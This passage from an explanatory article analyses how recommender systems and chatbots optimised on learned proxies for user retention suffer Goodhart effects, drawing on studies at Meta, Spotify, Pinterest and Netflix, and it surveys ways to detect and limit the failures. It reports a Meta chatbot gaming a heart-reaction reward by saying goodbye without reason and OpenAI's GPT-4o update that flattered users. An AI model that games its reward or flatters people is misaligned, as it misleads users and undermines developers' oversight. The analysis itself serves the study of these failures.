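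A retention label probably provides less information than one comparison. A comparison provides one bit when the two answers are equally likely to win. In Google's study, 2.3% of low-frequency users became high-frequency, so a label for that outcome provides at most 0.16 bits. Labels for all 2 million users would then provide as much information as at most about 316,000 balanced comparisons, before dividing the credit among each user's recommendations. This adjustment is rough because the theorem is stated in terms of comparisons, not bits.

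Several assumptions behind the formula also fit a recommender poorly:

- Aouad and colleagues assume that someone chose the pairs without knowing the rewards. The old policy chose what went into a retention log, and it favoured titles it expected to do well.
- Their starting policy is no better than random choice among suitable answers. A company's current recommender is already much better than that, so less of the gain remains.
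- Rewards are independent across answers. In a real catalogue, the outcome for one thriller says something about the next, which would make the bound too pessimistic.
- Rewards follow a normal distribution. The gold scores for the four prompts they examined were all skewed towards low values, and the scaling still held.

In the model, comparisons can be noisy, but the better answer is always more likely to win. This condition fails when the log is confounded, and more labels then increase confidence in the wrong ranking. The experiments also tested only selection among answers from a fixed model, and Aouad and colleagues leave policy training and human preferences for later work.

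### A chatbot trained on predicted hearts

The closest link between the two fields is a study at Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the company's chatbot to earn Love reactions, the heart emoji a user can attach to a message. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one.

They chose hearts partly because hearts were linked to retention, which they defined as being active between days 8 and 14 after the first active day. In a logistic regression that controlled for covariates such as the number of first-day prompts, a 10-percentage-point higher first-day heart ratio was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. The same difference was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. As with any proxy learned from logs, a common cause could explain the link, since people who enjoy talking to a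 chatbot may both leave hearts and come back.

The researchers then trained a reward model, P[Love], to predict whether a message would get a heart. It ranked a message that got a heart above one that did not about 85% of the time. Its average score also correlated at 0.95 with the change in live heart rates across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which had been optimized for hearts.

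Next, they trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on a mixture of rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, varying only the weight on hearts. They A/B tested each version on at least a million prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in P[Love] score | | +18% | +33% |
| Change in actual heart rate | | +9.7% | +28% |
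| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |

The actual heart rate rose with the predicted one, so P[Love] still predicted hearts. The actual increases were smaller than the predicted ones, as expected under regressional Goodhart. The comparison is rough, however, because the 95% interval for the 9.7% increase runs from about 1% to 19% and the scores come from a fixed set of prompts instead of live traffic.

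More worryingly, the version with the most weight on hearts began to say goodbye for no reason, sometimes turn after turn when the user typed gibberish. Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. This is causal Goodhart, because a pleasant conversation leads to both a goodbye and a heart, but an early goodbye does not make the conversation pleasant. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

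The goodbyes can account for only a small part of the gain. If the additional ones received hearts at the old rate, they would make up about 2 points of the 28% increase. Han and colleagues attribute most of the change to a more cheerful tone. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

The published A/B results cover hearts, not retention, so nobody outside Meta can say whether more users came back. Even if the link in the regression were entirely causal, the effect would be tiny. If the heart ratio means the share of messages with a heart, and half of users stay, an increase from 0.1% to 0.128% would raise retention by about 0.005 percentage points. The loss of follow-up questions could easily outweigh that.

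The study thus uses P[Love] as a proxy for hearts, and hearts as a proxy for retention. Gao and colleagues measured only the first kind of gap, between a reward model and the source of its labels. They name the gap between the labels and what people really want as the main limitation of their work.

### Conversation length and retention at Chai

An earlier chatbot experiment did measure retention. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment, run on Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. The researchers trained three reward models on users' behaviour. One predicted whether the conversation would continue, another whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a new one, and the third whether both would happen. Each version of the chatbot used one of these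 models to score four possible replies and showed the one with the highest score. Separate groups of new users were given each version, or one without a reward model, for 30 days.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

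The retention figures are relative changes with a margin of about 4.5 points each. All three reward models raised retention, so a proxy learned from short-term behaviour can work. But the model that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least, so a team choosing by conversation length would have picked the worst of the three for retention.

The optimization was also very mild. Choosing the best of four replies corresponds to a distance of 0.8, far short of the peak in the illustrative curve. The experiment does not show what reinforcement learning on the same rewards would have done.

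### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update three days later because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the most detailed account, explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

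OpenAI released the new model because offline evaluations looked good and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process included no evaluation for sycophancy. OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

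Return rates were also part of the decision, according to press reports. In their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) write that the share of users returning daily or weekly had become an important measure by that April. According to four employees, users in the A/B test preferred the version that OpenAI released and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's own account mentions usage patterns among its A/B measures but gives no return rates. In August 2025, OpenAI confirmed in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that the product is useful.

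If the employees are right, the episode is a poor example of a failed retention proxy. Training on ratings made the answers less honest and useful, but it also made users more likely to return, at least during a short test, so even a perfect predictor of daily returns would have favoured the same release.

Nobody knows how the update would have affected retention over months, because OpenAI withdrew it so soon. Many users complained at once, and users may tire of flattery. The cause is also not certain. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams blamed too much weight on well-liked exchanges, while OpenAI's published account gives an early assessment that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial individually, may have combined to cause the problem.

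### Where the parallel fails

Every member on the new policy produces a retention label after 90 days without being asked, so the service can refit its score to the new policy's own results. In language models, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) found in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that overoptimization tended to decrease when they repeatedly retrained the reward model on new feedback. Unlike them, the service has to wait three months for that feedback. Retention also reflects only what the service actually showed a member, whereas annotators can judge any answer a developer gives them.

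The delay and the noise make the gold curve almost impossible to draw for a recommender. Gao and colleagues could compute the gold reward at every distance, but the streaming service would need a separate long experiment for each point. Suppose one unit of gain in the illustrative curve is worth 0.1 percentage points of retention. Retention would be 0.045 points lower for a policy at distance 4 than for one at the peak. That is less than the standard error of 0.05 points in the four-million-member test described at the beginning, so the service could lose a third of its gain without noticing.

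Users also change over time, while a gold model always gives the same answer the same score. Training from human feedback often treats each prompt as unrelated to the last, but a member's reaction to a tenth thriller depends on the previous nine. Chatbots with regular users have this problem too. OpenAI admitted that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve.

The catalogue gives a recommender some protection that a language model lacks, because a recommender can show only existing titles, while a language model can write almost any text, including strange text that happens to score well. If the old policy showed 10,000 titles equally often, the largest possible KL divergence for one recommendation is $\log 10{,}000 = 9.2$, or a distance of 3.0, which is only a little past the peak in the illustrative curve. Real recommenders show some titles far less often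 than others, which raises this limit. The divergences also add up across recommendations, so the total over 100 recommendations could reach 921. Members liked every song in the monotonous queue of hits described earlier, but the queue still drove some of them away.

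## What live experiments with retention proxies have found

Nearly every published live test of a retention proxy reports an improvement, but few of the tests measured whether people were still coming back months later. Wang and colleagues at Google, for example, trained a random forest to predict a five-month transition but reported no live results on that transition. Spotify and *The Boston Globe* followed people for longer and checked their proxies against those people's later behavior.

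### Podcast habits at Spotify

Spotify's proxy predicts whether a listener will form a habit with a particular podcast. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, describe a model trained on people who had first listened to a show at least 60 days earlier. From a listener's tastes, it predicts how many days they will come back to the show over roughly the next two months, which the researchers call its stickiness. An existing model already predicted whether the listener would try the show at all. The new policy recommends the show with the highest value of

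$$P(\text{listen}) \times (1 + \text{expected return days}).$$

Suppose a listener has a 10% chance of trying an interview show and, having tried it, would return on one day. The same listener has a 6% chance of trying a history show but would return to it on seven days. The interview show scores 0.20 and the history show scores 0.48. The old policy would recommend the interview show because the listener is more likely to try it, while the new policy would recommend the history show because its score is higher.

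In the first live test, each user received one recommendation on a home-screen banner during a single week. Editors had picked 3 to 74 eligible shows for each of 12 markets. The researchers compared four policies and tracked listening for 60 days. For 37% of users, all four policies chose the same show. Among the rest, fewer people tried the recommended show under the new policy than under the old one, but they spent 81% more minutes with it on average and listened on 32% more days. Median minutes also rose by more than 80%, so a few heavy listeners can't explain the gain.

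This test also checked whether the proxy stayed accurate under the policy that maximized it, and Maystre and colleagues found that the predictions matched the observed results almost perfectly. The model could have predicted too many return days, because its training data included people who had found a show by searching for it, and they might have been keener than people who tapped on a banner. The streaming service's score had been too high in the same way for members steered to six topics.

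That is the best evidence among these studies that a learned proxy can survive optimization, although the optimization was mild. The policy chose among at most 74 hand-picked shows, so it had little opportunity to select large errors. The researchers had also shrunk the estimates for shows with few listeners, which limits such errors.

A second, more demanding test lasted nine weeks. It ranked a whole row of podcasts whenever a user opened the home screen, with tens of thousands of shows eligible. In the eighth week, users on the new policy listened to 1.7% more minutes of podcasts in total. During the first six weeks, 5.4% more users discovered a show and listened to it on at least three days, for at least two hours altogether.

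The 1.7% is much smaller than the 81% because it counts all podcast listening in the app, most of which had nothing to do with that row. It is also more useful to the company, because people switching from one podcast to another can raise minutes with a recommended show without raising total podcast minutes. The extra listening could still have replaced music, and neither result shows whether more people kept their Spotify subscriptions.

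### Discounts at *The Boston Globe*

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) used a learned proxy to decide which of a newspaper's digital subscribers should get a discount. A recommender can optimize a learned proxy in the same way, by fitting a score to past data and then looking for the policy that maximizes it. The score in this study predicted long-term revenue from what subscribers paid and read in the six months after an offer. Revenue depends closely on retention, because people who cancel stop paying.

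In August 2018, the newspaper gave 806 of about 45,000 subscribers an eight-week discount, from \$6.93 to \$4.99 a week. The researchers chose them at random, giving better odds to those who seemed likely to cancel. The discount costs the newspaper about \$15.50 for each subscriber who would have stayed anyway. It pays off only with subscribers who would otherwise have left, and much of the revenue from keeping them arrives later.

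The policy trained on the score would have given the discount to 21% of subscribers. Its predicted gain over three years was \$40 per subscriber compared with offering no discounts (95% interval \$10 to \$75). After a further experiment with six kinds of offer, the researchers estimated the total benefit at \$4–5 million. Both dollar figures are forecasts from the proxy, so they can't be evidence that the proxy was right.

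As an independent check, Yang and colleagues trained another policy directly on actual revenue over 18 months. Because they had assigned the discounts at random, they could use the same experiment to estimate what each policy would have earned over that period. The policy based on the proxy earned an estimated \$8 less per subscriber than the one trained on actual revenue, with an interval from \$24 less to \$5 more. It still did significantly better than offering no discounts, while policies trained only on revenue from the first one to six months were not detectably better than offering none.

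The proxy also failed when the researchers computed it from only one month of data. The discount was still running then, so the data could not show how subscribers would react when the price went back up. This problem is harder with a recommender, because its influence on members never ends.

The comparison is encouraging but imprecise, and Sigerson and colleagues note its low statistical power. The interval includes a loss of \$24 over 18 months, which would be large relative to a forecast gain of \$40 over three years. The policy also made only one decision per subscriber, whether to offer the discount, so it had far fewer chances to exploit errors than a recommender with a large catalogue.

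### Small gains on very large platforms

Reported effects are much smaller in tests on large feeds. At Pinterest, Wang and colleagues gave the ranking model credit for what users did later in a session after opening a recommended image, such as saving or downloading an image. In a separate test, they doubled the training weight of examples in which a user engaged with a kind of content that was new to them. Another Pinterest system, from *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), learned to predict whether users would return to content they had already seen. Its test had about 12 million users in each group.

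In Meta's test of its survey question about returning for similar posts, Bakhshi and colleagues raised a video in the ranking if the predicted chance of a positive answer was above 0.76 and lowered it if the chance was below 0.38. Videos in between kept their original scores.

| Test | What the recommender learned to favour | Length | Outcome closest to retention | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest, deeper sessions | Saves, downloads and screenshots later in the session | 3–4 weeks | Weekly active users | +0.1% |
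| Pinterest, new interests | Engagement with unfamiliar kinds of content | 3–4 weeks | Successful sessions | +0.1% |
| Pinterest, revisits | Returns to earlier content | 2 months | Users clicking on revisited content within 7 days | +1.42% |
| Meta, survey | A predicted intention to return | 14 days | Sessions per user | +0.030% |

The largest number in the table is the weakest evidence about retention because it measures clicks on revisited content, which that system was trained to produce. Pinterest's "successful sessions" have a similar weakness, since a session counts as successful if it includes at least one action such as a save, a search or a download, and Pinterest's rewards encourage some of those actions. The number of weekly active users is harder to increase just by changing what people do after they arrive.

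Meta's increase in sessions has a margin of error of 0.026 percentage points, so it only just differs from zero. The falls in reports of bad content (1.36%) and "not interested" responses (2.6%) were clearer. Users seem to have liked the new ranking better, but Bakhshi and colleagues say their results do not establish its longer-run effects.

Short-video apps can observe a return much sooner, so some use it directly as a reward. The system in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023) learned to minimize the time until the user's next visit, which usually came within several hours. It significantly improved retention in live tests. *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks* (2024) also rewarded quick returns, and next-day retention rose by 0.015% overall and by 0.069% among less active users.

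*Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes two live tests in which a Chinese video service adjusted its training labels when users showed signs of hesitating over a video. It reports that average seven-day retention rose by 0.67% in one test and 0.36% in the other.

These experiments avoid much of the prediction error in a learned score, but they still use short-term return as a proxy for long-term return. Someone who comes back tomorrow to finish a cliffhanger may not have formed a habit that will last three months. Even short-term return is hard to measure. *AURO* (2023) averaged the return rate over seven days because the one-day rate was too noisy, even in a two-week live test with an average of 25 million active users.

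### Early results that later reversed

Pinterest also reports a proxy that looked good at first and then seemed to reduce retention. The team had noticed that when users opened an image for less than a second, they rarely then saved or clicked anything and often left. So it trained the ranking model to predict these brief views and demote the images likely to produce them.

The first version used a one-second threshold for everyone, and overall results on the home feed improved. Over a longer measurement period, however, retention and engagement trended down among users outside Pinterest's core group. For core users, the chance of a useful action rose sharply once a view lasted about one second. For other users, it rose at about half a second, so the first version had penalized many of their useful views as failures. This version had also drawn activity away from other parts of the app.

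The team lowered the threshold to half a second for non-core users and retuned the penalty's strength. In a month-long test, successful sessions rose by 0.16%, and the trends in active users were positive for both groups. Because the team changed the threshold and the penalty together, the test does not show how much each contributed.

This was closer to causal Goodhart. The rule was wrong for one group of users, whose behaviour the overall average had hidden, and the home-feed measures missed an effect elsewhere in the app. Chance error does not explain why that group did worse. It was probably not extremal Goodhart either, since half-second views were common in the old logs.

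Facebook's ranking normally includes penalties for low-quality content such as clickbait. In one test, the company removed many of these penalties for a random group of users, so that the ranking followed predicted engagement more closely. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the group's impressions were up by about 0.4% after one month and it was more active by most measures, but after two years it was less active overall than users with the normal ranking.

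YouTube saw the reverse pattern when it lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and exceeded that of a holdout group. Cunningham and colleagues describe an earlier change, in 2012, when YouTube stopped maximizing clicks alone and began to maximize a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but YouTube reported a long-term increase in retention.

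Notifications are another example, because sending more of them is an easy way to bring people back in the short term. Sigerson and colleagues report that when Facebook tried showing only the relevant ones, time spent fell at first but was higher than in the control group after a year. Facebook would have rejected the change if it had judged it by early time spent.

At Instagram, Meta (2022) used a model that estimated how much additional activity a notification would cause, rather than how likely the user was to click on it. These can differ greatly, because someone who was about to open the app anyway may well click on a notification that had no effect on their visit. Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications with no decline in engagement. *Should I send this notification?* (2022) reports another production experiment, in which the best-performing version accounted for long-term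 effects, sent fewer notifications and had more daily active users than the baseline.

The reversals show that a month can be too short to discover that a ranking change reduces activity. They are not evidence of how often a learned retention score fails, because none of these older proxies was fitted to predict retention.

### Flat results at Netflix

The clearest report of repeated failure comes from Netflix. Steck and colleagues had sometimes seen offline gains disappear in live tests there. Three years later, Pan and colleagues wrote that models with better offline results often had flat or even negative effects on long-term satisfaction. They too usually blame the proxy reward. They consider the model's improvement real and recommend refining the reward until the better model also produces better live results.

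Their explanation is plausible, but a flat result alone does not establish it. A model more accurate on old data might fail to raise even the proxy reward once it starts choosing titles itself, or it might raise retention too little for the test to detect.

When a live experiment fails to raise retention, reporting the live proxy reward as well would help identify the cause. If neither rises, the offline evaluation was probably misleading. If the proxy rises and retention does not, a Goodhart effect is likely, but more than one kind could produce that result.

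Pan and colleagues do not report how many tests showed no clear change or how large the negative results were, and neither does Schultzberg's account of likes at Spotify. Both are evidence that these failures happen in practice, but neither gives a failure rate.

### How to read the published gains

In published tests, optimizing a retention proxy nearly always improved the measure the company chose. However, the rewards that companies write about are likely to be the ones they kept after trying others. Netflix repeatedly proposes a reward, trains a policy on it and runs an A/B test, and Pinterest narrowed roughly a thousand candidate features down to a few rewards. Nobody outside the companies knows how many attempts failed, so the success rate across all attempts is unknown.

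This selection also inflates the published effects (the winner's curse). Suppose the true effect of Meta's change on sessions was 0.015%, half the reported figure. A test of the same size would produce a significant increase about one time in five. Those significant estimates would average about 0.033%, slightly more than Meta reported. The true effect could therefore be much smaller than the published one, particularly if the company tested several versions.

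The tests were short, which could bias their results in either direction. Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop said that when a social media company changes its ranking, the effect on daily active users can take about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, it reaches only about 28% of that size after 14 days and about 48% after four weeks. In a YouTube experiment with more varied recommendations, the effect on the number of daily viewers similarly kept growing over more than four months. But at Pinterest, the effect of a new badge on daily active users shrank from 7% to 2.5%.

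Effects seem to change size more often than they reverse direction. Microsoft looked for experiments in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction, and found none. A published short-run gain in retention is therefore more likely than not to remain a gain in the long run, even if its size is unreliable.

Most of these results also come from mild optimization. Pinterest chose the weights on its new rewards so that immediate engagement stayed about the same. Meta adjusted only the videos for which its predictions were confident, and Spotify multiplied its long-term forecast by an existing prediction of whether the user would listen. These tests don't show that giving the same proxies five times the weight would produce larger gains, or any gain.

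### Measuring retention as optimization increases

None of these studies plots actual retention against increasing optimization pressure, as Gao and colleagues did with the gold reward for language models. Spotify's tests came closest because one group received recommendations based on the square root of predicted stickiness, a milder use of the proxy. A show with nine times the predicted stickiness of another got only three times the weight. But the tests measured listening rather than retention, and two strengths are too few to show where the outcome peaks. Meta compared three weights on predicted hearts for its chatbot but did not publish the effects on retention.

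The streaming service could run the missing experiment by fitting its score once and leaving it unchanged. It would train five policies on that score, each with a weaker penalty than the last for moving away from the old policy, and randomly assign members to one of the five or to the old policy. All six policies would stay fixed for 90 days. For each group, the service would record the average score, the share of members who stayed, and how far the recommendations and members' viewing differed from those under the old policy.

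If retention rose and then levelled off while the score kept rising, further optimization would be useless but harmless. If retention fell below that of the group on the old policy, this would be reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. The service would also learn whether the decline was gradual or sudden, which matters because some declines were sudden in the simulations by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt.

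The service could use the same experiment to learn something about the cause by fitting a second score to members left out of the first. Suppose the trained policy raises the first score by 5 points but the second by only 2. The 3-point gap would mostly come from chance errors in the first score that training had selected. If both scores rose by 5 points and retention did not change, the problem would be something the scores share, such as a hidden common cause or a linear trend extrapolated too far. The service could then check whether the scores failed only for members whose viewing went beyond the range in the old log.

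The main obstacle is the number of members required. With retention near 80%, each group would need about 2.5 million members for an 80% chance of detecting a 0.1 percentage point difference between two groups, or 15 million across all six. The experiment would also have to include policies that the company expects to be harmful. If the strongest policy lowered retention by one percentage point, the service would lose an extra 25,000 members from that group.

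A short-video app could run this kind of experiment more easily, because it can measure within a week whether people come back and already tests on tens of millions of them. The experiment would show where further optimization of the proxy stops increasing weekly return, though retention over several months might peak with less optimization.

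## Detecting the failure and limiting it

A company that lacks the resources to test several policies of increasing strength can still check the one it launches. It keeps a randomly chosen group of users, the *holdout*, on the old policy and later compares them with everyone else.

### Comparing the predicted gain with the real one

Suppose the streaming service leaves 1 million members on the old policy and gives each new release to 20 million others. After 90 days, the difference between the two groups' average proxy scores is the gain the proxy predicted, and the difference in the share of members who stayed is the gain the release achieved.

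| Release | Predicted gain over the holdout (points) | Realized gain over the holdout (points) | Share of the prediction realized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 80% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 50% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 29% |

Each realized gain has a margin of error of about 0.08 points. The small shortfall in release 1 is consistent with regressional Goodhart, and shrinking the estimates would have allowed for it. Release 3 is more worrying because it raised the score by another 0.9 points with no detectable effect on retention. Members are still better off than under the old policy, so this isn't reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, but there is little reason to optimize the same score further.

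The gap between the two gains is also a difference in calibration. With $\hat y$ for the score and $y$ for whether the member stayed,

$$\text{predicted gain} - \text{realized gain} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\hat y - y] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{holdout}}[\hat y - y].$$

The second term is necessary because return rates change for reasons unrelated to the recommender. On the short-video platform in *AURO*, users' average chance of returning the next day was about 70% in one week and 81% in another. A score checked only against the new policy's members could look badly wrong or perfectly right because of the week in which it was checked.

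The service can then check which members account for the error. Release 3's excess of 1.5 points could come from an 18-point error for the one member in twelve who now watches 4 hours a day, with no error for anyone else, which would suggest extremal Goodhart. A similar error at every level of viewing would make a hidden common cause more likely.

A holdout can mislead if the service stops updating the old policy, because that policy will rank new titles poorly and the new one will look better than it is. Some users may also encounter both policies. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) describes an experiment at the job-matching service Wantedly Visit that measured churn directly, by whether previously active users failed to return during the test. The experiment randomized recruiters, not users, so one user could see both versions, which would tend to shrink the measured difference.

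The main drawback is delay. A service that releases a new policy every month will have launched releases 2 and 3 before it has the 90-day result for release 1. Shorter tests give earlier but less precise results. *SWIM* (2026) reports a seven-day test on 5% of the traffic in Kuaishou's main feed, which has more than 400 million daily users. Seven-day retention rose by 0.048%, with a 95% interval from 0.01% to 0.09%.

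### Staying close to the old policy

A penalty for moving away from the old policy keeps members' behaviour near the range on which the service fitted its score, so it helps most with extremal Goodhart. It also leaves training less room to find errors in the score, but it doesn't correct a causal error. If the music service's penalty cuts the rise in likes from 4 to 2, the false gain falls from 20 points to 10, but the real gain is still zero.

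The penalty also prevents some real improvement. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* reports that a standard penalty for departing from logged actions either failed to stabilize training or made the policy learn too little from the data. The Kuaishou team instead gave less weight to examples where the current policy differed most from the one that collected them.

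Limiting drift in the situations a policy reaches is harder than limiting drift in its actions alone, because it requires an extra network to estimate how much more often the new policy reaches each situation than the old one did. Liu and colleagues found that earlier work had trained this network too little, so the penalized policies still entered situations the old policy never reached. Training it more thoroughly greatly reduced the problem.

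### Pessimistic scores and ensembles

A pessimistic policy ranks options by a cautious estimate, such as the predicted effect minus two standard errors. Of the two films compared earlier, the niche one had a predicted effect of +5 points with a standard error of 3, and the popular one +3 with a standard error of 1. Their cautious estimates are −1 and +1, so the popular film ranks higher. Like shrinkage, this counteracts regressional Goodhart, but the cautious estimate is deliberately lower than the best guess. The drawback is that the policy avoids titles with little data, so it never collects more data on them.

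Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*, applied the idea at the social media company ShareChat. The recommender ranked videos by a weighted sum of nine predicted behaviours, and they wanted to find the weights that would best serve long-term growth. They randomized the weights for 4.5 million users over three weeks, then used $\pi/\beta$ weighting to estimate how other weights would have performed. They warn that maximizing this estimate directly runs into Goodhart's law, so they maximized the lower end of its confidence interval instead.

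This works only if the confidence interval has its stated coverage. When a few users have most of the weight, the usual interval is too narrow. In simulations, a correction for this reached the intended 95% coverage with up to 60 times fewer observations than the usual interval needed.

Even with a large amount of data, retention was too noisy to learn from. The interval for the new weights' effect on the number of retained users included gains of up to 300%, which no ranking change could produce. The researchers therefore used a proxy reward learned from past A/B tests. They tested the resulting policies on two short-video platforms for two weeks each.

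| Relative change, 95% interval | Platform A (6.4 million users) | Platform B (10 million users) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | +0.04% to +0.27% | +0.03% to +0.51% |
| Next-day retention | −0.05% to +0.07% | +0.01% to +0.25% |
| Time on the platform | −0.07% to +0.34% | +0.08% to +1.14% |

On platform A the proxy rose with no detectable change in retention, while on platform B both rose. The policy on platform B also used different weights for different feeds, which may explain part of the difference. Neither test included a policy trained without pessimism, so the results don't show how much pessimism contributed.

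Neural networks rarely come with standard errors, so researchers often train an *ensemble* of several reward models and use how much their scores differ as a measure of uncertainty. Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues both proposed such methods for language models in 2023. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes these methods as penalizing answers with uncertain scores while the policy trains.

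Ensembles miss any error that all their models share. If the streaming service fits five straight lines, each to a different million members, all five will predict about 76% retention at 4 hours of viewing a day, typically differing by half a point, while the true figure is 58%. If it fit five curves instead, their predictions at 4 hours would typically differ by about 6 points, which would give some warning. But if the music service trained five models on its log, all of them would predict 5 more points of retention for each like, however flexible they were.

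Eisenstein and colleagues' method requires training and running several models instead of one, and the benefit may be modest. When Liu and colleagues tried it in their language-model environment, it improved the true reward only slightly over the starting policy.

### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu and colleagues' own method considers every possible true reward that has a given correlation $r$ with the proxy under the old policy. It finds the one under which the new policy would do worst, then trains the policy to do as well as possible under it. This amounts to maximizing the tightened floor described earlier, so the policy is penalized only for movement beyond what raises the proxy. The table applies the formula to two candidate policies.

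| Candidate | Proxy gain | Divergence | Floor if $r = 0.6$ | Floor if $r = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1.0 | 1.2 | +0.24 | +0.70 |
| Ambitious | 1.5 | 4.0 | −0.16 | +0.77 |

The choice of policy depends on $r$, the assumed correlation between a score's credits and the real effects of recommendations, and the service can't measure this correlation. Hidden causes such as free time make the score correlate more strongly with retention than its credits do with those effects, so the service would tend to set $r$ too high and choose too ambitious a policy. If $r$ isn't too high, the method guards against errors of any kind in situations that the old policy covered, though it gives up gains that are likely but not guaranteed.

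In the five simulated environments described earlier, policies trained this way had better worst-case results than policies trained with a divergence penalty and did about as well on the true reward. A variant that assumed the true reward was a weighted sum of known features did less well when the proxy left out features of the true reward, as retention scores usually do.

### Refitting the score after each release

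The service can refit its score on data from members under the new policy instead of restraining the policy. This helps with extremal Goodhart, because the data now include people who watch 4 hours a day. It also helps when studios relabel their episodes, since the next fit will give topics less weight. Regressional Goodhart remains, because every fit has new chance errors for the next policy to select. Each round takes 90 days, during which members still get recommendations from the flawed policy.

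Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, supply a theory of this cycle. They call a prediction *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ the data that result from deploying that model, and $\ell$ the prediction error. Refitting then follows the rule

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

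A model is *performatively stable* if refitting it to the data it produces gives the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges quickly to such a model if the error function is smooth and strongly convex (curved upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount) and if small changes to the model cause sufficiently small changes in the data. If any of these conditions fails, refitting may never converge.

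The last condition is doubtful for a recommender that always shows the highest-scoring title. For example, two titles might each add 3 points of retention when few people see them and 1 point when everyone does. After the service shows everyone the first title, refitting scores that title at 1 and the second at 3, so the service switches to the second. The next refit reverses the scores and the service switches back, and this cycle repeats indefinitely. A policy that changes its recommendations gradually would avoid the cycle.

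Stability also doesn't mean that the score is the best available or that retention has improved. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the first point with a biased coin, which can be recast as two equally large groups of members. Let $X$ be 1 for one group and −1 for the other. The score is $0.5 + \theta X$, and the true chance of staying is $0.5 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$, where $\varepsilon$ is how strongly the score influences that chance. With $\mu = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the results are as follows.

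| Score | $\theta$ | Predicted, first group | Actual, first group | Mean squared error | Retention overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence | 0.100 | 60.0% | 62.0% | 0.2360 | 50% |
| Stable, $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ | 0.125 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.2344 | 50% |
| Lowest error, $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$ | 0.167 | 66.7% | 63.3% | 0.2333 | 50% |

The score with the lowest error is less well calibrated than the stable one. Its error is lower because it pushes the groups further apart, which makes their behaviour easier to predict. Overall retention is 50% in every row, because the theory measures how well a model predicts, not whether members benefit.

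The theory also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data, but the weekly swings in *AURO* contradict this. The service could at least use its holdout to correct for a general rise or fall.

Language-model developers have tried to reduce the resources needed for refitting. Huang and colleagues consider retraining the whole reward model in every round too resource-intensive, so they update a small part of it using the policy's internal activations. Their method raised win rates on a standard chatbot benchmark by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points. However, it uses no new human judgments and instead treats the answers that the reward model already scores highest and lowest as the better and worse examples. A similar update for retention would contain no information about which users had actually left.

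### Why refitting can leave a causal error in place

New retention data are not enough either if the service only observes which members like songs and which stay. At the music service, free time drives both likes and retention. Suppose the service enlarges the like button again with each release, adding 4 likes per member each time, and refits the score after every release.

| Data used for the fit | Likes, busy members | Likes, members with free time | Fitted score (%) | Forecast for the next release | Actual retention |
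|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old log | 2 | 10 | 40 + 5 × likes | 90% | 70% |
| After release 1 | 6 | 14 | 20 + 5 × likes | 90% | 70% |
| After release 2 | 10 | 18 | 0 + 5 × likes | 90% | 70% |

Refitting lowers the constant but does not change the slope. After each refit, the score is perfectly calibrated for members under the current policy, but it again predicts a gain of 20 points from the next 4 likes. Pooling equal amounts of data from before and after the first release would reduce the slope only from 5 to 4 points per like.

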